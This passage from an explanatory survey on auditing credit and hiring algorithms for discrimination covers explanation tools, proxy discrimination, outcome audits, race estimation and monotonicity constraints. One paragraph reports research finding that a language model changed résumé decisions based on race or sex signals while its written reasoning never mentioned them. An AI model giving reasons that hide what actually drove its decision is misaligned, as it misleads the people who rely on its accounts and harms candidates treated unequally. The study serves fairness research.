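They first tried the method on scores where they could check the answer. For a simple published score that predicts whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, the copy recovered the three true weights and gave the other inputs zero weight. The Chicago police had released 16 pieces of information about people with arrest records and said that their risk score used only eight. The copy's curves for the other eight, which included race and sex, were flat.

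With COMPAS, the copy and the model of actual reoffending agreed closely about previous offences but not about race or sex. COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. It also overrated the risk of women and underrated that of men. Tan and colleagues consider the method's main advantage to be that it can reveal a bias, such as this one about sex, without anyone having to suspect it in advance. They warn that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

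The copy of COMPAS was poor, however. It was typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale, and more complex copies did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that their data lacked something COMPAS uses. If so, and if the missing information helps to predict reoffending, both models should tend to err on the same people. The two sets of errors were slightly correlated for COMPAS (between 0.10 and 0.13), but hardly at all for the other scores they examined. The copy's race curve may therefore partly reflect the missing information. It is evidence that COMPAS scores differ by race among people who look alike in the available data, but not proof that COMPAS uses race.

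*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) describes a later method that adds the most important pairs of inputs to the copy, so that an auditor can find and remove biased combinations. The method relies on experiments that assign decisions at random, which online advertisers run routinely but a court could hardly run.

### Finding facts that settle a decision

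A logically sufficient explanation is a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever else is in the file, and that would no longer do so if any fact were dropped. The lender approves anyone who earns more than $35,000 and has at most one month overdue. Gus's approval has one such explanation, his income together with his single overdue month. Dora's refusal has two, because her income and her four overdue months are each enough to refuse her. To find an explanation, a program goes through the facts one at a time and drops each one unless some possible applicant who shares the remaining facts would get a different decision.

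If every sufficient explanation for a decision mentions the protected attribute, changing that attribute alone would change the decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) extends this test to proxies. It counts an explanation as proxy discrimination if the explanation leaves out the protected attribute but every real person it fits has the same value of that attribute.

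Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a small network trained on German credit data rates as a good risk. The explanation is that he is older than the median, has savings outside the most common category, had a short previous loan, is single and wants to buy a car. It doesn't include sex, but the data contain no single woman borrowing for a car, so only men fit the explanation. They conclude that the decision was biased.

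They then ask whether a comparable woman would do as well. A woman of similar age, savings and loan length who isn't single also gets a good rating, so they conclude that Yahya was treated fairly. Both conclusions depend on judgements that the logic can't supply. The first relies on a gap in the data, since single women do buy cars on credit, and the second depends on whom people decide to count as comparable. The demonstration is also small. It uses a one-layer network and reduces every input to yes or no. Still, the method identifies which facts in a particular file act as the proxy, whereas a difference in approval rates provides no information about Yahya.

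### How far the tools can be trusted

If two tools explain the same decision differently, the applicant cannot know which to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one tool's explanation and against refusing it in another's. Experiments with six methods on four datasets confirmed that disagreement is common. When the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86% of their answers they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

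Some disagreement is harmless, since LIME's weights and SHAP's shares measure different things. But *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which studies how sorting a numerical input into bands affects explanations, warns that a reader cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact.

Comparisons of quality also favour different tools. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations back into predictions and checked how well these matched the black box's. SHAP came first of four methods and LIME last. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the stability of explanations of a neural network, with anything under 50 counting as highly unstable. On census data, SHAP scored 13.5 and LIME 17.8. DeepLIFT, which traces a score back through the network's layers, scored 85.0, but it needs access to the network's internals.

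Blattner and Spiess ran the tests most relevant to a lender. They used American credit records from 2009 to 2017 to train four models, from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Companies and the researchers then applied their tools to name four main reasons for each of 3,000 rejections, since lenders seldom give applicants more than four.

One test looks for another applicant who closely matches the rejected one on the four named inputs. If the model approves this lookalike, something else must have mattered. Another test improves the four inputs and checks whether the model now approves the applicant. Good explanations should give low figures in the first two rows below and high figures in the last two:

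| | SHAP | LIME | Four random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes approved, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Approved after changes, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Approved after changes, logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On complex models, LIME was thus barely better than naming inputs at random, while SHAP identified reasons that nearly all similar applicants shared. But the SHAP column includes only tools that picked the inputs that most raised the predicted risk. Two other SHAP tools picked the largest effects in either direction, so they could name something in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. For these two, the model approved roughly a fifth of similar applicants, by the reported averages. Two of the three LIME versions also picked effects in either direction, which may explain part of LIME's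 poor result.

Good tools still disagreed with each other. On average, two SHAP tools shared 2.4 of their four reasons for the logistic regression but only 1.3 for complex models. Much of the disagreement among the better tools came from closely related inputs, such as payments 30 and 60 days late, and disappeared when Blattner and Spiess grouped these inputs.

They also tested whether tools could identify the inputs behind a gap in approvals between minority and other applicants. In the complex models, giving both groups the same distribution of the top three identified inputs raised the ratio of their approval rates by 23 or 24 percentage points, compared with 10 to 12 for three random inputs. But identifying such inputs was not enough to remove the gap. In a shorter paper with the same title, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) reported that deleting them and retraining did not make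 the models fairer and often made them much less accurate. Automated searches that weighed accuracy against the gap during training did better.

All these tests assume an honest lender, but people can make explanations look fair when the model is not.

### Editing what a language model represents

Large language models that screen job applications are a harder case, because nobody has a readable model of free text that performs comparably. The reasons such a model gives when asked may be worthless. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex, such as the name. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the signal, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

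Karvonen and Marks confirmed earlier findings that instructions not to discriminate work in simple tests. But when they made the task more realistic by adding a description of the company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing candidates' names would not have been enough to prevent bias, because models also favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

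The remedy works on the long lists of numbers, called activations, that a model computes at each layer as it reads. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on artificial texts about people from two groups and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race, and they found another for sex in the same way. Whenever the model reads a new résumé, the program replaces each activation v with

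v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

where v · u measures how far v points in the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the group averages were 3 and 7, every résumé would get a reading of 5 on this scale, and everything at right angles to it would stay the same.

They tested the edit on four models with public weights. The gaps always fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. This was true even for the college signals, although the directions came from artificial texts that had nothing to do with colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

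The edit leaves the model free to learn about race and sex but limits how it can use what it has learned. It does not prove that the model no longer discriminates, because a model could represent race in ways that a single direction misses. The results cover only Black and white, male and female candidates, and most of the tests left out the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters would include. Karvonen and Marks showed that a small change in context can easily undo a remedy that passed earlier tests, and such a change could undo theirs too.

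### What defenders concede and still claim

Blattner and Spiess concede that they had no independent record of the true reasons for any decision, so they could only compare tools with one another and with random or closely related inputs. They are highly confident that explanations cannot replace training a model toward a goal such as smaller disparities. They also accept that a short list of reasons may lose important information about unusual cases, and they did not test the inherent value of readable models.

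They still maintain that some tools reliably identify important reasons even in models with hundreds of inputs, and that a bad tool is a bigger problem than a complex model. They also don't see the difficulty of advising rejected applicants as an argument for simpler models. A model with few inputs leaves out many of the things people could do to become better borrowers, so advice based on it may be clear but incomplete.

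*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) raises the more basic objection that explanations based only on queries can never certify a model as fair. It recommends readable models or direct inspection of the weights. Defenders of unrestricted models can accept the objection and choose inspection, since these models also have weights to examine. But inspection requires the owner's cooperation. Karvonen and Marks found similar biases in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they tested their remedy only on models whose weights anyone can download.

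## The case for testing outcomes instead of reading the model

Even an auditor who gets the weights of a lender's network may learn little from them about discrimination. Some legal scholars, economists and computer scientists would rather have the auditor run the model on the files of people whose race or sex is known and compare how the groups fare. They look for discrimination in the model's decisions about people rather than in its formula.

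In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make the strongest claim, that it is mathematically impossible to determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code. That holds for computer programs in general but not for every lending model. Anyone can predict what a list of three rules will do, and can tell that a network without negative weights is monotone without running it. It is harder to dispute the weaker claim that someone who can predict every decision may still miss a disparity, as with the rule that approves everyone in North.

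### Why a list of inputs reveals little about a gap

Discrimination law often works by banning inputs. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, tested how much a ban achieves. They simulated mortgage applicants with about fifty characteristics each, based on real applications from Boston in 1990. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 2,000 of these applicants and used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others. The predicted risks differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants when race was an input, and much of the difference remained when race was removed. Also removing the ten inputs most closely correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, because the other inputs together carried much of the same information.

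Gillis and Spiess simulated the defaults too, so the size of the gap is not evidence about real lenders. In their simulation, race had no effect of its own on default, so the groups could differ in risk only because they differed in other ways. Even a perfect forecast might therefore have shown a gap. The experiment shows that removing inputs may not remove a gap, whether or not the gap is justified.

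Their other experiment concerns reading a model to find what causes a gap. They drew ten samples from the same population and fitted a lasso, a regression that keeps only the most useful inputs, to each. The selected inputs varied considerably from sample to sample. Yet for each racial group, the spread of predicted risks was similar across the three models whose predictions they plotted. Someone looking for the cause among the selected inputs would have blamed different ones each time for much the same gap.

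This is a good argument against judging a model by its list of inputs, but a weaker one against reading the model at all. Only one model decides Gus's application, and Gillis and Spiess acknowledge that models with similar group results can treat individuals differently. The lender's additive model correctly showed that Gus was refused the loan because of his postcode, though it could not show how many others in group B were refused for the same reason.

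### Examining the choices people made

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the algorithm that scores applicants from the one that trains it. Once people have chosen the outcome to predict, the inputs to collect and the past cases to learn from, the scoring algorithm follows from them more or less mechanically, so Kleinberg and colleagues would look for discrimination in those choices.

In one example, a woman sues a real estate company that hires few women. Its algorithm predicts a salesperson's sales in the first year. Her experts retrain it to predict sales over two years, and find that the disadvantage for women disappears while the company's total sales hardly change. The company would then struggle to defend its choice to predict first-year sales. Outsiders can also repeat the original training. If they get much better predictions from the same data, the company may have weakened its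 model on purpose, or not tried very hard.

All this requires the training data, which most outside auditors never see. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make companies store the data and hand it over in a dispute. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

### An outcome audit of the lender

The auditor first chooses a population, and the choice can decide the result. These are the approvals of the lender's original network:

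| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| South | 0 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

An auditor who tested only people in North would find no gap. In South, group B does slightly better. The overall gap of 40 percentage points comes entirely from where the two groups live. Gillis and Spiess found something similar when they applied a single model to two parts of their simulated data. The racial groups' predicted risks were much alike in the more rural areas but quite different in Suffolk County, which includes Boston.

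They propose a "discrimination stress test", modelled on the tests in which American banks must show that they could survive a recession. A regulator would run every lender's model on the same population before the lender used it, and would keep the exact sample secret so that lenders couldn't adjust their models to it.

The conclusion drawn from the table also depends on which people the auditor treats as comparable. The lender looks innocent if the auditor compares only people with the same postcode, and no gap can appear if they compare only people who match on every input the network uses. Gillis and Spiess regard the choice of comparison group as a normative question for lawmakers and regulators, who have given little guidance on it.

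The auditor also needs to know each person's group, which is often difficult outside an invented example. The auditor can then compare error rates as well as approvals. Among people who would repay, the network approves 100% in group A and 67% in group B. It also approves one of the two defaulters in group A and neither of the two in group B, so group B does worse on every comparison. Hardt and colleagues compared groups in this way using about 300,000 real credit scores from 2003, without knowing the formula behind the scores. With a single cut-off for everyone, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers who would not default.

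Error rates are only as reliable as the recorded outcomes used to calculate them. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only the women who interviewed badly. The firm's records would then make women look less productive than they are, misleading both an auditor and an algorithm.

Auditors can also compare the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender charges one group more than its risk warrants, loans to that group should be unusually profitable. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reports an audit of an online lender, which found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. This suggests that the lender's algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men. The test does not cover people who were refused a loan.

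The auditor then asks whether chance could explain the gap. If the auditor shuffled the group labels among the ten applicants at random, a gap of at least 40 points in either direction would appear in 132 of the 252 possible arrangements, or 52% of the time, so chance could easily explain the gap. With the same approval rates among 100 applicants, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would produce such a gap. An auditor who can query the model can test thousands of people, but then even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Gillis and Spiess therefore propose that the regulator decide how large a gap to tolerate.

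### Searching for a less discriminatory model

American credit regulators no longer recognise disparate impact. Where the doctrine does apply, a plaintiff can overcome a defence of business need by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, which meets the need equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

The lender's rule list may be one, since it makes fewer mistakes than the network. It approves 40% of group A and 60% of group B, so the gap falls from 40 points to 20 and now favours B. But among applicants who would repay, it approves 67% of group A and 100% of group B, the reverse of the network's rates. The rule list is therefore as unfair as the network by the standard of equal opportunity, but to Dora instead of Gus.

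The models in Rudin's Rashomon set are all about equally accurate, but some will have smaller gaps between groups than others. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) infers that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases of disparate impact, and argues that firms should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that such an algorithm is too easy to find in hindsight. A plaintiff could write a rule that approves only the past applicants who repaid, and everyone who applied later. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data, but it is useless. Model builders normally catch such rules by testing on data that nobody has used yet, but by the time of a trial both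 sides have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by its expected performance on future applicants. A court would have to judge whether that expectation is reasonable, and should be more sceptical of a complicated model than of a simple one.

A firm might object that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable, because one group repays more often. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness by

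U = share of repayers approved − λ · share of defaulters approved,

where λ is the relative cost of a bad loan. Let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the groups, r₁ and r₂ their repayment rates, with r₁ the higher, and n₊ and n₋ the total numbers of repayers and defaulters. An alternative with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists if and only if the firm's model scores no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) · (r₁ − r₂).

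Suppose two groups of 50 contain 40 and 35 repayers, and λ is 1. A perfect forecast approves all the repayers and no one else. The smallest change that equalises the approval rates is to turn away five repayers from the first group, which leaves 70 of 75 repayers with loans, so U* is 0.93. The lender's network scores 0.58 on its own ten applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the limit matters only for models of extreme and often unrealistic accuracy. But the alternatives in this theorem rely on knowing who will repay, so the result refutes the claim that a gap is mathematically inevitable but doesn't give the lender a better model.

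Finding the alternative with the smallest gap can also be very hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any improvement exists is as hard as the subset sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a given total. No known method solves every large case quickly. But a firm that knew its whole population could efficiently get as close as it liked to the smallest gap. The difficulty is therefore a poor excuse if only substantial improvements matter under the law.

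They also tried the simplest possible search on census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000. For each type of model they trained 10,000 versions, by resampling the training data or changing the random start. They then imitated a firm that trains 100 versions, picks the one with the smallest gap between men and women or other groups on a second set of data, and uses it on new people. The changes are relative to the average version:

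| Model | Gap (percentage points) | Usefulness | Pick really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new start | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

The reductions are small but statistically significant, and the random forests also became slightly more useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant improvement. The last column shows that, with random forests, the firm usually rejected a version that turned out to have a smaller gap on new people. This poses a problem for the law, and Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing firms for having considered and rejected a better model.

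Other methods search more deliberately. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, set limits on both kinds of error and use an optimiser to look for a linear model with a smaller gap. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) says that this method can show conclusively whether such a model exists, and proposes comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a statistical test for whether an alternative exists. The test's chance of a wrong answer falls to zero as the data grow, provided that any improvement is large enough to matter in practice. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses how long a firm must keep looking.

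Lenders already do some of this. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by researchers at the advocacy group Upturn and elsewhere, draws on 35 interviews with people who work in fair lending. Many said that their firms search for alternatives when a model fails a test. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. But methods varied widely, and one person complained that regulators still provided "no metrics".

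### When the auditor has to guess people's race

American mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but other lenders generally may not ask. Auditors therefore estimate it from names and addresses, usually with Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(area | race),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The CFPB relied on such estimates in a series of cases against car lenders, starting with an $80 million order against Ally Bank in 2013. Republican staff in Congress called the method junk science.

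An auditor who doesn't know which groups the lender's ten applicants belong to might label everyone in North "A" and everyone in South "B", which is right for eight of the ten. The network approves all five people labelled A and one of the five labelled B, so the auditor would estimate a gap in approval rates of 80 percentage points, twice the real gap.

Wrong labels alone should have made the gap smaller. Each labelled group is a mixture, with four people who belong in it and one who doesn't. If the mislabelled people were typical of their real groups, the approval rates would be

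0.8 · 80% + 0.2 · 40% = 72% and 0.8 · 40% + 0.2 · 80% = 48%,

a gap of only 24 points. But they aren't typical. Hana got her loan and Emil was refused partly because of their postcodes, which are also the reason the auditor mislabelled them.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in real data. They linked 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, most of whom had stated their race, to the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record, so they could differ by race only through those three factors. The researchers then estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and address. This method labelled almost a third of Black voters as white.

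The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid in premiums than the white average. For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced everyone's premium with the average for their stated race, so that only the mixing of groups could change the result.

| Group | Stated race | Mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
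| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Using estimated race understated the gap for Hispanic and Asian drivers but overstated it for Black drivers by 29%, or by 31% after adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment. This is probably because the method favours an area's largest group, so it tends to label white people in mostly Black areas as Black, and Black people in mostly white areas as white. The estimated groups therefore live further apart than the real ones, which widens the estimated gap because premiums depend on where people live. Xin and colleagues warn that such audits can give false reassurance as well as false alarms.

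One reply is to report a range instead of a single figure. Suppose the auditor of the ten applicants knows only that four of the five people in North belong to group A, and one of the five in South. Everyone in North got a loan, and so did one person in South. If that person belongs to A, the approval rates are 100% for A and 20% for B. If that person belongs to B, the rates are 80% and 40%. The gap is therefore between 40 and 80 points, so the auditor can be sure, without knowing anyone's group, that group B does worse. With real data, the range may be too wide to support a conclusion.

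Xin and colleagues also suggest that a trusted third party could hold the data on race. Gillis and Spiess have a neater solution. In their stress test, the regulator's population data already includes race, so the lender never has to ask for it. But the regulator would need every input that each lender's model uses, which can mean hundreds per person. The result would also describe the regulator's population rather than the lender's own customers.

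### When two models leave identical records

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that seem very different morally but produce the same statistics. Perfect data on race would not solve this problem. Two imaginary banks, Alder and Birch, illustrate it. At each, half the customers belong to group A (a = 1) and half to group B (a = −1). In group A, 88% of customers repay, compared with 12% in group B. The gap is this large to keep the mathematics simple.

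Alder has each customer's financial record, x₂, which equals 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters, plus random noise. It also has the language the customer speaks at home, x₁, which reveals the group exactly, so x₁ = a. Its score is x₁ + x₂. Two customers from different groups with the same financial record therefore get scores two points apart, which looks like profiling.

Birch uses only income, x₃, measured on a suitable scale. The odds that a customer repays are e^(2x₃), whatever the customer's group, but people in group A tend to earn more. Lending by income doesn't seem directly discriminatory.

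At Alder, the odds of repayment start at e^(2a) for a customer's group, and the financial record multiplies them by e^(2x₂). The result is

e^(2a) · e^(2x₂) = e^(2(x₁ + x₂)),

so the odds depend on Alder's score exactly as they depend on Birch's. Hardt and colleagues also chose the incomes so that Birch's scores have the same distribution in each group as Alder's. A file listing every customer's group, score and repayment would look statistically the same at both banks. Any test that uses only those three facts must clear both or condemn both.

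The remedy would differ, though. To satisfy equalized odds, each bank can subtract *a* from its score. Alder then lends on the financial record alone, which few people would oppose. Birch has to take a point from everyone in A and give a point to everyone in B, even when their incomes are equal, which looks like disparate treatment.

Hardt and colleagues answer that their measures are meant to reveal concerns for someone who knows the field to investigate, not to prove a model fair or unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues' approach suggests another answer, since their auditor can also run the model. Changing the language in a customer's file while keeping the financial record fixed changes Alder's score by two points but not Birch's. The limit therefore applies only to auditors who have records but cannot query the model, as under New York's hiring law.

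This answer partly supports people who want readable models. The auditor has to think of testing language and know that it stands in for group, whereas anyone who read Alder's formula would see language in it. But reading has limits too. Hardt and colleagues point out that income could equal x₁ + x₂ for every customer. Both formulas would then always give the same score, and the data could not show which inputs cause repayment. And if people in group B earn less because employers discriminate against them, an auditor could not find that out by reading Birch's formula or by running it, however many times.

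## What a guarantee about inputs proves about discrimination

The result of an outcome audit depends on which people the auditor tests, but a monotonicity constraint holds for every possible applicant. This makes the constraint attractive as a protection against discrimination too. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) proposed this use and worked out how much the constraint protects groups.

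### A network that preferred worse grades

Researchers trained a small neural network on the records of American law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grade average and law school admission test score. A law school that selected students with this network would prefer someone with a grade average of 2.7 to someone with 3.5 if both had scored 15 on the test. Between two students with a grade average of 2.5, it would prefer the one who scored 10 on the test to the one who scored 15. A model built from many small decision trees made similar mistakes.

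Very few students score as low as 15. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, repeats the experiment with data in which the average test score is 36.8, and 15 is about four standard deviations below that. The network therefore had almost no examples of such low scores to learn from. Wang and Gupta point out that clean data could cause the same fault. If one large university gave every student a 2.7, some excellent students would have that grade.

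Wang and Gupta propose two kinds of constraints. Some prevent a model from penalising people for something good, such as higher grades. Others favour the less fortunate, in the sense that being poorer never lowers a score if nothing else differs. They call both kinds deontological because the constraints are rules about how to treat each person, whereas measures such as statistical parity concern the consequences for groups.

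They tested the idea on 27,234 law students, on the 30,000 Taiwanese card holders whom Chen and Ye later studied, and on 619,327 requests to DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. The last model predicts whether the website will class a project as "exciting", which depends partly on whether donors fund it in full. The first three rows show accuracy on test data and the last two show AUC:

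| Data | Constraint | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, 2 inputs | better grades or test scores never lower the score | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit cards, 2 inputs | paying later never lowers the predicted risk (1 month) | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit cards, 24 inputs | the same, for 6 months | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School projects, 2 inputs | a poorer school or more pupils reached never lowers the score | 0.517 | 0.518 |
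| School projects, 28 inputs | the same | 0.746 | 0.746 |

Without constraints, the models broke these rules. The two-input credit model rated people five or six months behind on payments as safer than people two or three months behind. It was trained on only 122 clients who were at least three months late. The two-input project model gave schools at the second-highest of four poverty levels lower scores than schools one level richer, regardless of how many pupils the project reached.

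The constraints seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, but some of these figures are nearly uninformative. Since 94.86% of the law students passed, a model that predicted success for everyone would have been about as accurate as any of the others. With two inputs, the project model was hardly better than chance. Only the credit model with 24 inputs clearly lost accuracy. Wang and Gupta attribute this loss to chance in the sample, because accuracy on the training data fell by only 0.09 points. They may be right, although the loss amounts to about 70 more mistakes among 6,000 test clients.

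All the models in the table are additive and none is a deep network, so the experiments show that an unrestricted network can break an ethical norm and that a constraint can keep an additive model from breaking it. Sivaraman and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. Their repair of ordinary networks left accuracy at 85% on heart disease and 84% on income. The TensorFlow tutorial models the law students with a lattice, which can combine the two inputs in ways an additive model cannot, and the constraints did no harm there either.

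### Better off in each state, worse off overall

A constraint on poverty compares people who are alike in every other input. It does not compare the poor with the rich as they actually are. Imagine a lender whose model receives only two facts about applicants, their state and whether they are rich or poor:

| | Poor approved | Rich approved | Share of the poor | Share of the rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
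| First state | 90% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Second state | 30% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The model satisfies the constraint, because in both states a poor applicant has the better chance. Yet the overall approval rates are

poor: 0.2 · 90% + 0.8 · 30% = 42%; rich: 0.8 · 80% + 0.2 · 20% = 68%.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Most poor applicants live in the state where the lender approves few people, and their ten-point advantage there is too small to offset the low approval rate. Whether this is discrimination depends on why the lender approves so few people there, and the constraint has no bearing on that.

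Wang and Gupta proved that the constraint still limits the gap. Take a score that is never negative and never lower for a poor person than for a rich person with the same other inputs x. Let C be the largest value of the density ratio

p(x | rich) / p(x | poor),

which measures how much more common a set of inputs is among the rich. Lemma 1 then states that

average score of the rich ≤ C · average score of the poor.

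The proof first gives the rich the approval rates of the poor in each state. By the constraint, this can only raise the average approval rate of the rich, here from 68% to 78%. The proof then replaces the share of the rich in each state with C times the share of the poor, which is at least as large. The result is C times the average approval rate of the poor.

In the example, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the first state and 1/4 in the second, so C is 4. The lemma limits the approval rate of the rich to 4 · 42% = 168%. No approval rate can exceed 100%, so this bound doesn't rule out any possible rate.

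The lemma's limit cannot be tightened, because some monotone models reach it. The rule "approve everyone who lives in North" never favours a member of group A over a member of group B with the same file. Since 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live there, C is again 4, and the approval rates differ by a factor of 4, the most that the lemma permits.

Adding inputs usually weakens the bound. If two inputs are independent within each group and each has a largest ratio of 4, the largest ratio for the pair is 16. If some combination of inputs occurs only among the rich, no finite C exists. The bound is useful where the two groups have similar files, but an auditor would have less reason to expect a large gap there.

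For yes-or-no decisions, Wang and Gupta derive a tighter bound. In the two-state example, it implies that the approval rate of the rich is at most 1.82 times that of the poor. The actual ratio is 1.62. But to calculate the bound, an auditor must know where the approved applicants of each group live, and anyone with such records could normally measure the gap directly. A similar bound applies to equal opportunity.

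Statistical parity does not guarantee monotonicity either. In Wang and Gupta's example, men and women have the same range of heights, and a sports team accepts every man above the middle height and every woman below it. The team accepts half of each sex, but at any height it accepts everyone of one sex and nobody of the other.

### Whether the constraint can widen a gap

Lemma 2 shows that imposing the constraint cannot make the poorest group worse off on average when the model is replaced by the closest monotone function, meaning the one with the smallest total squared change in scores. This replacement can lower the richest group's average score and raise the poorest group's, but never the reverse, so the richest group's lead over the poorest cannot grow.

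With more than two groups, the lemma covers only an average. One takes the drop in average score from each poverty level to the next, adds up the drops and divides by the number of levels. The middle levels cancel out, so the result depends only on the richest and the poorest. A particular pair can do worse, as in this invented example with three poverty levels:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
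| Score in first state, before | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Score in first state, after | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Score in second state, both times | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share living in first state | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Average before | 68 | 52 | 32 |
| Average after | 60 | 60 | 32 |

The constraint does not allow the score to fall from 80 to 60, and the closest monotone scores are both 70. The gap between low and high poverty shrinks from 36 points to 28, as the lemma guarantees. But the gap between middle and high poverty grows from 20 points to 28, because the correction helped the middle group and left the high-poverty group's scores unchanged.

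Training a model under a constraint need not lead to this closest function, so the measured effects matter more than the lemma. For the school projects, Wang and Gupta looked for the largest amount by which the selection rate at any poverty level exceeded the rate at a poorer level. They also calculated it among the exciting projects alone, to test equal opportunity:

| | Parity, without | Parity, with | Opportunity, without | Opportunity, with |
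|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 0.00704 | 0.00017 | 0.00707 | 0.00037 |
| 28 inputs | 0.00751 | 0.00261 | 0.00397 | 0.00331 |

The constraint removed 98% of the parity violation with two inputs and 65% with 28. Wang and Gupta believe it removed less with 28 because the density ratios give weaker bounds with more inputs. But all the violations were below one percentage point even without the constraint, so the experiment cannot show what the constraint would do to a gap as large as the 26 points between the two states.

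The project model also receives the poverty level as an input. A lender that wanted the same guarantee for race would have to give its model race as an input, and the constraint would let the model favour group B by any amount. If the lender applied the constraint in both directions, race could have no direct effect, but postcode could still act as a proxy for it.

### Where the effect of a dropped attribute goes

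According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), most scholars have assumed that a lender avoids disparate treatment under American law by leaving out protected characteristics, unless it deliberately picks other inputs to harm a group. A small regression shows what can happen to a characteristic's effect when a lender leaves it out.

Another bank's loan officers used to score people by income in thousands of dollars, but took ten points off for members of group B:

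past score = 20 + income − 10 · B,

where B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. In group A, three people earn $50,000 and one earns $30,000. In group B, one earns $50,000 and three earn $30,000. A linear model trained on both columns recovers the officers' formula exactly. Without the group column, it can only match the average past score at each income, which is 67.5 for those who earn $50,000 and 42.5 for those who earn $30,000. The formula becomes

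score = 5 + 1.25 · income.

Income now counts for a quarter more than it did with the officers, because a low income also signals membership of group B. The general formula for the new weight is

old weight + (effect of B) · Cov(income, B) / Var(income) = 1 + (−10) · (−0.025) = 1.25.

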